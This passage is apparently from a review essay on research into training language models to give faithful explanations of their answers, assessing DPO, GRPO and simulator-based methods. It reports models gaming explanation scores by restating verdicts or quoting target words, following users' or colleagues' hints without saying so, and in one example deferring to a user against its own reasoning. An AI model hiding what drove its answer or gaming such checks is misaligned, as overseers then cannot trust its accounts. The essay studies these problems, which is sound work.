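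The score builds on the weight of evidence, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines as log(P(e | h) / P(e | not h)), where h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. It is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For example, a tissue measurement that is more common in malignant tumours has a positive weight for the hypothesis that a tumour is malignant. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals how much the evidence changes the log-odds of the hypothesis. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) applies the same quantity to explanations that score the importance of each input feature, and treats each explanation as a hypothesis about which features matter.

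Zhao and Daumé start from the weight-of-evidence form, which compares how likely the model is to write the explanation for "truthful" and for "deceptive". Their experiments use the log-odds form instead because the probability of a long text is harder to estimate and depends on its length. The two forms would be equal if the probabilities were perfectly coherent, but a language model's probabilities depend on the order of the text, and the log-odds form puts the explanation before the verdict. The score therefore measures how much the explanation would shift the model's verdict if it judged the review again. The model reached its actual verdict from the review alone, so a false reason can score well if it would shift the model toward that verdict.

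The model's initial confidence also does not affect the ranking, because it is the same for all 80 explanations of a given verdict. The preferred explanations are therefore those after which the model gives the verdict the highest probability.

### Explanations of fake-review verdicts

The experiments use 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Half of each set is fake. The models are Mistral 7B, Llama-2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B. Without further training, models such as Llama-2 and Mistral did little better than guessing at which reviews were fake, so Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned all three on labelled reviews. This raised their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, to 94% on hotels and 93% on products. The fine-tuned models give the verdicts and write the baseline explanations, with an example written by GPT-4 in the prompt.

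Most of these explanations scored below zero (61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral). Taken literally, these scores mean that the explanations usually support the opposite verdict, but some of the negative scores may come from the way the score is calculated. The fine-tuned models had learned to give a verdict straight after the review, and the score inserts an explanation between the two. Any unfamiliar text there might make a model less certain, and a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 is enough for a score of −1.7. Scoring an irrelevant paragraph would have shown how large this effect is, but Zhao and Daumé report no such test.

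They computed the scores with three versions of the prompt to check whether its wording matters. The rank correlation between versions (Kendall's, which is based on how many pairs of explanations two rankings put in the same order) was between about 0.2 and 0.6. They describe the scores as relatively robust, but a correlation of 0.2 means that two prompts agree on the order of only 60% of pairs, and 0.6 means 80%, where chance would give 50%. This disagreement probably harms training less than these figures suggest, because the training pairs come from the extremes of the ranking, where reversals should be rarer.

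DPO raised every model's average score on both tasks, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The table also gives the results of a second test, described below, in which a student model learns to imitate the verdicts.

| Reviews and model | Verdict support before DPO | After DPO | Student F1, verdicts only | With explanations from before DPO | With DPO explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
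| Hotels, Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products, Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products, Llama-2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Zhao and Daumé also report the gains as percentages, from 43.1% to 292.3%, but these mean little when scores can be zero or negative. The largest is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1 on hotel reviews, a smaller gain in points than either of the other models made on the same reviews. Three of the six average scores were still negative after training.

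They attribute Mistral's remaining negative score on hotels to a ceiling, since the model can learn only from explanations it sampled. Its best explanation of each hotel review scored −2.1 on average, but the trained copy averaged −0.5, above that supposed ceiling. The comparison is not exact, because the first average comes from training reviews and the second from validation reviews. Still, it suggests that DPO did more than teach the copy to imitate its best samples, perhaps by exaggerating whatever distinguished them from the worst.

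### Restating the verdict

One candidate is visible in the paper. For each of two reviews, Zhao and Daumé print an explanation from before DPO and one from after. Both later explanations open by restating the verdict, which neither earlier one does. One of the later explanations begins "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and the other introduces three main reasons why the review is deceptive.

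Restating the verdict in an explanation could raise the score without adding any evidence. To compute the score, the model gets the explanation and then has to supply the verdict. A sentence such as "The review is truthful" makes "truthful" a more likely verdict, even if nothing useful follows it. Explanations with such a sentence should therefore tend to rank higher, and DPO would train the copy to include it.

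In the hotel example, the score rose from −2.7 to 2.0, but the explanation does not seem to have improved by nearly as much. Both versions cite the specific details in the review. The later one adds that the reviewer sounds annoyed, and supports this with a misquotation that changes the review's "view" to "gift".

The earlier version, on the other hand, deserved its low score, because one of its reasons did not suit the verdict. This reason was that the reviewer recommends another hotel, which according to Zhao and Daumé is more often a reason for a "deceptive" verdict. The model had copied it almost word for word from GPT-4's example in the prompt, including the claim that it is "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review".

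Two examples are too few to show how often the trained copies restate their verdicts, or how much of the gain this explains. A simple check would be to delete the restatements before scoring, or to add one to each of the earlier explanations and see how much their scores rise. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the intended task, would show up under DPO. Restating the verdict would be a good example.

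### Teaching a student to imitate the model

Zhao and Daumé recognise that explanations could become more consistent without becoming more faithful, so they test faithfulness separately, using a method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2022. A student model learns to imitate the verdicts of the fine-tuned model, the teacher. The student trains on 10 or 20 reviews, each with the teacher's verdict and an explanation. It then judges new reviews without explanations, and its F1 score measures how well its verdicts match the teacher's. This is a form of simulatability test, with the student as the observer. The training set is small because a student with many examples learns well enough from the verdicts alone.

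DPO explanations helped the student more than the earlier ones in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With Llama-2 on hotel reviews, the student did slightly worse with the earlier explanations than with none.

This largely answers the worry about restated verdicts. The student already receives the verdict during training, so a sentence that repeats it adds no information, and at test time there is no explanation to copy from. Repetition might give the verdict more weight in the student's training, but the effect is probably small, since the student can copy the word from a few tokens earlier. The reviews and verdicts were the same in each comparison, so something about the DPO explanations other than restated verdicts probably helped.

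Faithfulness may not be what helped the student, though. The teacher is good at detecting fake reviews, so anything that makes the student better at detecting them also brings it closer to the teacher. An explanation that names real signs of a fake review can therefore help the student even if the teacher relied on other signs. It would have been useful to compare the results with those from another model's explanations of the same verdicts, as Mayne and colleagues did, or to shuffle the explanations among reviews with the same verdict. If the student did just as well with shuffled explanations, it would have learned only general themes, such as that genuine reviews contain details.

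The gains are also uncertain. The largest, 9.7 points, comes from Yi-1.5 on product reviews, where verdict support rose the least. With ten examples, the student's F1 was 68.0 ± 11.8 with the earlier explanations and 81.9 ± 8.1 with the DPO ones. With 20 examples, the difference shrank from 13.9 points to 5.5, and for Llama-2 on product reviews it shrank from 4.3 points to 0.4. The test also evaluates a whole set of explanations at once, as Zhao and Daumé note, so it can't show which ones are faithful.

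The student test is modest evidence that the DPO explanations contain more useful information about the verdicts, but it is much better evidence than the rise in verdict support. It is still unclear how much of that information is about the teacher rather than fake reviews in general.

### How to measure which words mattered

Admoni and colleagues compute attribution agreement from two lists of numbers, one giving the influence of each input word on the answer and the other giving its influence on the explanation. Many methods, known as word-attribution methods, produce such lists.

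They mainly use LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many copies of the input, hides a random selection of words in each, and records how probable the original output is for each copy. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

log-probability of the output ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and bᵢ is that word's influence. If hiding "debt" lowers the log-probability of "refused" by 2 on average, the influence of "debt" is about 2. Admoni and colleagues use 500 copies for each output. They apply the same procedure to the explanation, treating its whole text as the output. The model does not write a new explanation for each copy, because LIME uses only the probability of the original one.

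Their other method is a version of integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input x′ and moves to the real input x in small steps. At each step, it measures how sharply the log-probability F of the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input, and it adds up the results:

influence of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real input). The formula uses the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, so an input can be halfway between a blank and a word. LIME removes words completely, whereas integrated gradients adds them gradually, so the two can give quite different results.

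To compare the two lists, Admoni and colleagues rank the words in each list by influence and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ ( m(m² − 1) )

where m is the number of words. Suppose a loan application has only four words, and their ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1 for the answer and 3, 4, 2, 1 for the explanation. The squared differences add up to 2, so the agreement is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the explanation reversed the order completely, the agreement would be −1. Every word counts in this formula, including the many that hardly matter, so random changes in the order of unimportant words can move the score a good deal.

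Some agreement may also come from copying. The prompt asks the model to write out the option it chose, for example "D. windy". Hiding "windy" in the list of options makes that output less likely, so "windy" is measured as having a high influence on the answer and on any explanation that repeats it. Like a restated verdict, this would raise the score without revealing why the model chose that option.

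### What the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains

Admoni and colleagues collected these lists in the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which contains over 23,000 decisions by two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each decision comes with five explanations and six lists of influences, one for the answer and one for each explanation. Computing the lists took about 139,000 attribution runs and hundreds of hours of GPU time. LIME needed about one minute per example, compared with four for Parcalabescu and Frank's method.

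Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same agreement scores. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 18.6 when it was right and 18.2 when it was wrong. (Admoni and colleagues multiply all scores by 100, so the maximum is 100.) Low agreement therefore doesn't help identify wrong answers.

The researchers chose rank correlation for training because it separates the five explanations much better than cosine similarity, which also takes the size of each influence into account. On ECQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the best and worst explanations differed by an average of 27 points in rank correlation, but only 1 point in cosine similarity. They interpret the wider spread as a sign that rank correlation detects real differences in quality.

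The wider spread could also be noise. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that repeated runs of LIME on the same input give different results because LIME hides words at random, and that larger samples reduce the problem but take longer. If the rankings were unrelated and covered 70 words, a plausible length for a question with five options, the best and worst of five rank correlations would typically differ by about 28 points, slightly more than they did on ECQA. A gap of this size is therefore not evidence of real differences in quality, though it doesn't prove that the differences are noise. Running LIME several times on the same explanation would be a direct check. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for image classifiers and measures stability as the average rank correlation between runs.

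### Results of training on attribution agreement

For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, DPO raised the average agreement from 18.2 to 20.6 (20.2 in the paper's first version). This is a small change, equivalent to 0.024 on the usual scale for correlations, but larger than the margin of error of about 0.2 points in the first version. A gain on new questions would be very unlikely if the training pairs were pure noise, so at least part of the signal is real. In the first version, this model also gained about 2 points on two sets of questions it had not trained on. The average for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B barely changed on ECQA, going from 22.5 to 22.7.

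Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Admoni and colleagues trained another copy of the model to reproduce the best-of-five explanations, which DPO used as preferred examples, and its average agreement fell to 10.7. They included this baseline to isolate the contribution of the rejected explanations, and on these figures the contrast between good and bad examples is essential.

But if the best explanations shared features that made them faithful, imitating them should have helped at least a little. One possible reason for the fall is that agreement depends on the model's probabilities as well as on the text. After training on a particular style of explanation, a model may give that style a high probability regardless of the question, which would change the influence of each word. Two models could then write the same explanation and get different scores.

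Using a separate copy also means comparing the influences on the original model's answer with an explanation from a model with slightly different weights. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only "approximate self-consistency". Recomputing the influences throughout training would avoid the problem, but they expect it to take a lot of computation and possibly be unstable.

They also tried the method on a model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B, using ECQA. The average score of the worst explanation rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and that of the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. On these numbers, the method did not work on Qwen2.5. The rise of 0.04 is far smaller than the margin of about 0.3 that they give for the worst explanations of Llama-3.1-8B, and the only sizeable change was the fall in the median. They write that the result "closely mirrors"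 their central findings and take it as evidence that the method is not specific to one architecture, which seems too generous.

Training did little harm to the model's accuracy or the plausibility of its explanations. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by less than one percentage point. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average rating was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after.

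### Disagreement between attribution methods

The improvement from training on attribution agreement did not show up when models were evaluated with a different attribution method. If the training makes explanations more faithful, any sound attribution method should show the improvement. In an appendix, Admoni and colleagues train models with integrated gradients and evaluate them with LIME. Four of the eight average scores rose and four fell, none by more than half a point, which is about the size of the margins of error. They report that training with LIME and evaluating with integrated gradients works no better.

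The two methods agreed on which explanations to prefer about as often as random picks would. They chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three choices overlapped by about 60%. The appendices don't break these figures down by model or dataset, so the methods may agree somewhat more in some settings than in others.

Attribution methods often disagree. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared three of them on the same set of possibly fraudulent transactions, with six features per explanation. LIME shared 41% of its features with SHAP, a method based on game theory, and only 23.5% with TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees. Admoni and colleagues see such differences as a sign that each method captures a complementary aspect of the model's reasoning.

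That is more plausible for methods that partly agree than for LIME and integrated gradients, which agree no more often than chance when they rank the same explanations. If both were noisy measures of faithfulness, they would sometimes favour the same explanation for the same reason, and the overlap would exceed 20%. Only one of them may track faithfulness, or neither may, and the results don't show which. A gain that disappears with a change of attribution method is not much use to someone who wants to know whether a lending model's explanations have become more faithful.

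Admoni and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They trained only on rank correlation, yet cosine similarity often improved too, which they interpret as a sign that the benefit goes beyond the measure they optimised. But both measures compare the same two lists of influences from the same LIME runs, so if LIME is wrong about which words mattered, both will be wrong. The gains are also small. In the first version of the paper, the average cosine similarity for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA rose from 8.05 to 8.10, with a margin of 0.12. The largest relative gain in the average was 11.6%, from 1.46 to 1.63, for the smaller model.

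A more convincing test would measure something other than attribution. *Faithful Serum* (2026) uses attribution to guide the explanations but evaluates them by what happens when the input changes (a counterfactual test). Its method, which needs no training, identifies which words drove the answer, then adjusts the model's attention, which controls how much each earlier token affects the next one, while the model writes its explanation. Ordinary explanations were often unfaithful by the counterfactual test, and the adjustment improved them significantly across several models and benchmarks.

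## Rewarding explanations that name what changed the decision

Attribution methods only estimate which words mattered, and different methods often give different estimates. It is more direct to change the input and see whether the answer changes. If a lending model approves an applicant who has "a job" but refuses her when the form says "a temporary job", the word "temporary" made the difference, and an explanation of the refusal that doesn't mention it omits something important.

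### The inserted-word test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) turned this idea into a test. The researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a word inserted. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't contain the inserted word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

They chose the words to insert in two ways, at random and with a helper model trained to find insertions that change the answer. On one dataset, the helper exposed an unfaithful explanation for up to 46% of the questions, and combining the two methods raised the maximum to 59%. These results show that unfaithful explanations are easy to find, but not that half of all explanations are unfaithful, since one insertion that produced an unfaithful explanation was enough for a question to count.

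Later versions of the test are simpler. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), GPT inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, 20 times for each input. Other researchers add a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", because models often follow such hints without mentioning them.

The test still compares outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency applies here too. But the test does establish by experiment that the answer would have been different without the addition. It can't show why the addition mattered or whether the rest of the explanation is true.

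### Phi-CCT

A model can always pass the original test by repeating its whole input in every explanation, because the repeated input includes the inserted word. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) close this loophole with Phi-CCT, a score that also counts insertions that did not change the answer. Phi-CCT simplifies their earlier Correlational Counterfactual Test, which needed the model's token probabilities.

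Suppose researchers test 100 insertions and get these results:

| | Answer changed | Answer did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the addition | 40 | 10 |
| Explanation does not mention it | 10 | 40 |

Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes/no facts, influence and mention:

Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

Here a is the number of additions that were influential and mentioned, b the number influential but not mentioned, c the number mentioned but not influential, and d the number that were neither. In the example, the numerator is 40 × 40 − 10 × 10 = 1,500 and the denominator is √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 2,500, so the score is 0.6. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means mentions are unrelated to influence.

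If the model always mentions the addition, a and c are both 50 and the other two are 0, so the top of the formula is 0. The same happens if it never mentions the addition. (The bottom is 0 as well, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but either way the model gets no credit.)

### Turning the test into a reward

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) train models on a version of this score in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Because a correlation describes a whole dataset, they instead reward each explanation separately. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an addition that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

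The average reward in the table above would be 0.8. A model that always mentioned the addition would earn 0.5, no better than chance, and so would one that never mentioned it, because half of the additions were influential. If only 10 of the 100 additions had changed the answer, a model that never mentioned them would earn 0.9. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept sampling additions until half of them were influential.

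They used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Shao and colleagues popularised in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each question, training goes roughly as follows:

1. Compare the model's answers with and without the addition to see whether the addition was influential.
2. Show the model the altered question and its answer, and sample 16 explanations.
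3. Search each explanation for the addition and assign a reward of 0 or 1.
4. Compute each explanation's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights so that explanations with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose "temporary" changed the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each explanation that mentions the word has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If only one explanation mentions it, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If none does, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so training can reinforce mentioning the word only if the model already does it sometimes.

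Nobody has to write an example of a good explanation. Zhao and Daumé, and Admoni and colleagues, used DPO to train on preference pairs collected in advance, whereas GRPO scores explanations that the model writes during training.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about whether one sentence follows from another and about everyday social situations. They trained separate copies for each of two kinds of text added to the questions. One was a random adverb or adjective, inserted by grammatical rules and filtered for naturalness. The other was a hint that someone, such as a friend or teacher, favours a wrong answer. The table gives Phi-CCT for copies tested on the same kind of addition they were trained on.

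| Model and addition | Test questions, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains on familiar kinds of question are large. The table shows that they generalize unevenly across datasets, although Cheah and colleagues call the generalization consistent. With hints, Qwen's gain carried over fully to new datasets, while Llama kept about a third of its gain. With random words, both models scored close to zero on new datasets.

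One possible reason is that hints allow a shortcut. The model sees its own answer before it writes the explanation, and every hint favours a wrong answer, so if the answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed it. A model could therefore earn most of the reward by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer agrees with the teacher's. This inference would often be right, but an outside observer could make it just as easily, so it wouldn't require knowledge of how the model reached the answer. The rule would also carry over to new datasets and be useless for random words. Scoring the rule by itself would have shown how much of the gain it could explain.

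There was little transfer between the two kinds of addition. Cheah and colleagues highlight one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama, which they attribute to training on random words and testing on hints. They find this surprising and suggest that the model may have learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In their table, however, 0.178 is the score for training on hints and testing on random words, up from 0.048. The score for the direction they describe is 0.057, compared with 0.038 for the untrained model. Qwen showed almost no transfer on the test questions in either direction. If the table is right, they no longer have the main evidence for their argument that random words teach a more abstract rule.

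### Detecting an influence without stating it

Before using reinforcement learning, Cheah and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on an easier task. They showed the model a question and the addition, asked whether the addition changed its answer, and trained it to reply "yes" or "no" correctly.

The models learned to do this on familiar data, but the exact scores are uncertain. The paper's text reports that supervised training raised Llama's score on hints from 0.036 to 0.664 and Qwen's from 0.032 to 0.607. All four numbers also appear in the table of reinforcement-learning results, so they seem to have been copied into the wrong passage. The table for the supervised models gives Qwen 0.592. It gives Llama 0.271 when trained on hints but 0.623 when trained on random words, and shows a similar reversal when the test uses random words, so the two Llama rows have probably been swapped. If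 so, the correct figure is 0.623. The text also attributes a score of 0.691 on new datasets to supervised training, but that is another reinforcement-learning result, and the supervised table gives 0.132.

The qualitative finding holds regardless of these numbers. When the supervised models explained their answers, they failed to mention influences they could detect when asked directly, and often wrote that the word did not affect their decision.

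The yes/no question names the word that might have mattered, while an explanation requires the model to pick out that word from everything else in the input. The training also never rewarded the model for writing about that word. Karvonen and colleagues likewise had more success with yes/no questions about edits than with full explanations. The difference matters to users because someone who doesn't already suspect that an applicant's postcode mattered won't know to ask about it and has to rely on the explanation.

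### Shorter explanations and quoted words

The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when the explanations did not mention the added word. Cheah and colleagues call this a "risk-averse" strategy, since a short explanation is less likely to include the added word by accident. They warn that short explanations may also leave out context that a human overseer needs. They found no sign that the models copied large parts of the prompt to guarantee that they mentioned the added word.

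The method for detecting mentions is a bigger problem. A program searches the explanation for the inserted word or a variant of it, but does not check whether the explanation treats the word as a reason. The examples in the paper's appendix include both false positives and false negatives.

In one example, the question is whether a sentence about a model posing as a soccer player implies that she "is smilingly doing a shoot". Qwen answers "yes" when "smilingly" is left out and "maybe" when it is included. Before training, it explained that the first sentence doesn't mention smiling, which is a good account of why the answer changed. The program gave this explanation a reward of 0, apparently because it did not accept "smiling" as a variant of "smilingly". The copy trained on hints gave much the same reason but quoted "smilingly", and earned a reward of 1.

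In another example, the word "tutorially" changes Llama's answer to "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". The trained model's explanation is that the person would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

When a hint changes a model's answer, the model can simply add a remark about the hint to its explanation. After a colleague's opinion changed the trained Qwen model's answer from B to C, the model gave the usual reasons for C and then added that the colleague's answer was correct. A reader would learn that the model agrees with the colleague, but not that it would have answered B without the hint.

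The appendix contains too few examples to show how common such cases are, but these examples make it hard to tell how much of the rise in Phi-CCT came from better reasons and how much from quoting the right word.

### Labels from before training

Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the untrained model to identify which additions were influential and did not update these labels during training. The trained model might no longer respond to the same additions. They write that the gains may partly come from its decisions "drifting toward the stale labels".

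GRPO is used here only to change the explanations, but the weights it adjusts also produce the answers. A model rewarded for mentioning a teacher's hint might therefore start to rely on such hints more often. As with explanation-consistency fine-tuning, its explanations could then become more accurate because its decisions had changed to fit them.

The researchers did not measure how much the decisions changed, or whether the model got better or worse at the tasks. They also describe the evaluation inconsistently, basing the score on the trained model's current decisions in one passage and on the original model's in another. If they used the original model's decisions, drift can't have inflated the score, but the trained model was explaining answers it might no longer give. Recomputing the labels at every step would fix this, and they call it the natural next experiment. Another solution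 is to let the original model make the decisions and use the trained copy only to explain them, as Zhao and Daumé did.

### One-word explanations

A simpler approach is to work out in advance which word mattered most and train the model to name it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) does this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, which is built on Llama-2. The tasks are to judge the sentiment of a tweet, decide whether one sentence implies another, and sort news headlines by topic.

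They hide each word of the input in turn and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls:

influence of a word = P(answer | full input) − P(answer | input with the word hidden)

They then use the most influential word to write explanations in three styles. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the *attribution* style is just the word "hate". The *redaction* style is the tweet with "hate" blacked out. The *counterfactual* style changes one word in a way that should flip the answer, as in "I love waking up early". Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each style and task on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to preserve its other abilities.

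*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* uses self-consistency checks to score explanations. Each check involves editing the input based on the explanation and asking the model again. The explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes. The table gives the share of the 13B model's explanations that passed.

| Style | Tweets, before and after | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
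|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140, 0.255 | 0.177, 0.299 | 0.185, 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110, 0.204 | 0.317, 0.306 | 0.149, 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303, 0.595 | 0.243, 0.192 | 0.049, 0.417 |

Across both sizes, 15 of the 18 scores rose. Training only on the correct answers to the tasks brought little or no improvement, so the explanations seem to have helped.

Most of the scores are still low, partly because the test is harsh. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training on tweets passed only 30% to 34% of the time in the attribution style, because often no single word decides the answer. Suppose the lending model that scores applicants out of 100 required 80 points for a loan instead of 60. An applicant who lost 25 points for heavy debt and 25 for her postcode would still be refused if either problem disappeared. "Heavy debt" would therefore fail the test,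 although debt alone would have been enough to cause the refusal.

### Whether the model became easier to flip

The score can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. If training makes a model less sure of its answers, hiding almost any word may change them. This could have happened on two of the three tasks, where accuracy fell after training in the attribution style. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on headlines and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs, and the 7B model's fell from 75.0% to 53.2% on headlines. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

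The results on tweets are more convincing because accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% for the 13B model and the share of faithful explanations almost doubled. On headlines, the 7B model's score and accuracy both fell, so lower accuracy did not guarantee a higher score. Hiding random words and counting how often the answer changed would have settled the matter.

The comparisons before and after training also use different sets of explanations, because Doi and colleagues discard any that break the instructions, for instance by editing two words when the prompt allows one. This makes little difference in the attribution style, since the 13B model followed the format on at least 84% of inputs even before training. In the counterfactual style, the model gave only 1,072 usable explanations for 5,000 tweets before training and 4,516 after. Those 1,072 tweets may have been unusually easy or hard.

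### Transfer to other styles and tasks

A model that passes one test may not have learned anything more general, so *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* recommends training a model on one style of explanation and testing it on others. Doi and colleagues followed this advice and report consistent improvements. After training to name the most important word in a tweet, the 13B model was also better at blacking out words and at editing tweets to flip the answer. Naming a word that supports an answer looks quite different from writing a sentence that contradicts it, so this is better evidence of general learning than a gain within one style.

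However, some of the comparisons use very few explanations. The model trained to name words gave only 175 usable redaction-style explanations for 5,000 tweets, down from 1,291 before training. All three styles also require the same skill, finding the word that the answer depends on.

The improvement transferred reliably to new tasks only in the attribution style. Training on tweets raised the score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and by 0.044 on headlines. When the prompt allowed several words, models trained on single words still scored higher in that style (for the 13B model, 0.435 compared with 0.234). Removing more words makes the answer more likely to change, but the improvement in the attribution style held when Doi and colleagues compared explanations of the same length.

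Doi and colleagues also looked at which words appeared in explanations that passed. After training on tweets, the model chose words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. They interpret this as a sign that the model did not rely on a fixed heuristic. But most people would choose the same words without knowing anything about the model. A useful test would be to show a different model only the text and the answer, and measure how often it picks a word that passes.

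### Letting a simulator judge the reasoning

Another model can check, at least roughly, whether an explanation gives an added word as a reason, which a program that looks for the word can't do. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if it lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would answer to an altered question.

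In the main experiments, the original question contains a hint and the altered question does not. The simulator reads the original question, the model's chain of thought and its answer, then predicts how the model would answer the altered question. A remark that a colleague is correct would not help the simulator much, because the reasoning has to indicate whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

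If a chain of thought misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the hint's influence. Hase and Potts keep a rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely. Its aim is to make the model state when it follows a hint, not to stop it from following hints.

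In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and did not mention her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

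Hase and Potts measure success with the G-mean:

G-mean = √( share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared )

In the table of 100 cases above, both shares are 0.8, so the G-mean is 0.8. As with Phi-CCT, always or never claiming an influence scores 0, because one of the shares is then 0.

Training gpt-oss-120b raised its G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On pairs of sentences, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with fewer than 3% false alarms. A simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. The best prompting method, which described the test to Qwen3-235B, scored 25 points lower than training.

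Reinforcement learning without the rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that training with rewriting reached in two. It also did worse on kinds of hint that were absent from training, levelling off at about 67% compared with 81%. It lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning made explanations shorter in Cheah and colleagues' experiments, so the effect on length seems to depend on the set-up.

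Because the reasoning comes before the answer, training can change how the model decides as well as what it discloses. Writing "I will adjust my response" might now cause the model to defer. To limit such changes, Hase and Potts mixed in the model's answers to questions without hints, which was meant to keep those answers stable, and chose reward weights so that hints would change answers about as often as before. They warn that larger weights can make the model follow hints more. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

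### Hints are easier than ordinary changes

The method helped much less on ordinary questions. In a second set of experiments, a language model altered the questions freely, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and some of that gain had nothing to do with the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the benefit of reading the chain of thought rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. On the other two, simulators that saw only the answers also improved, which suggests that the answers had become more predictable. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, there was no gain.

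Hase and Potts offer a plausible explanation. A hint is obvious to comment on, but a model can't predict which of many possible changes the simulator will have to consider. They tested this by moving the hint to the altered question, so that the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. The model had no indication of which kind of hint to discuss, and discussing the wrong kind did not help the simulator.

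The training also failed on hints against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these hints, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new questions. Training on hints also did not transfer to the freely altered questions, or vice versa.

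A lending model trained this way might readily report that it followed a loan officer's suggestion, but there is little reason to expect it to also become better at reporting the effect of a postcode.

### An earlier, more pessimistic result

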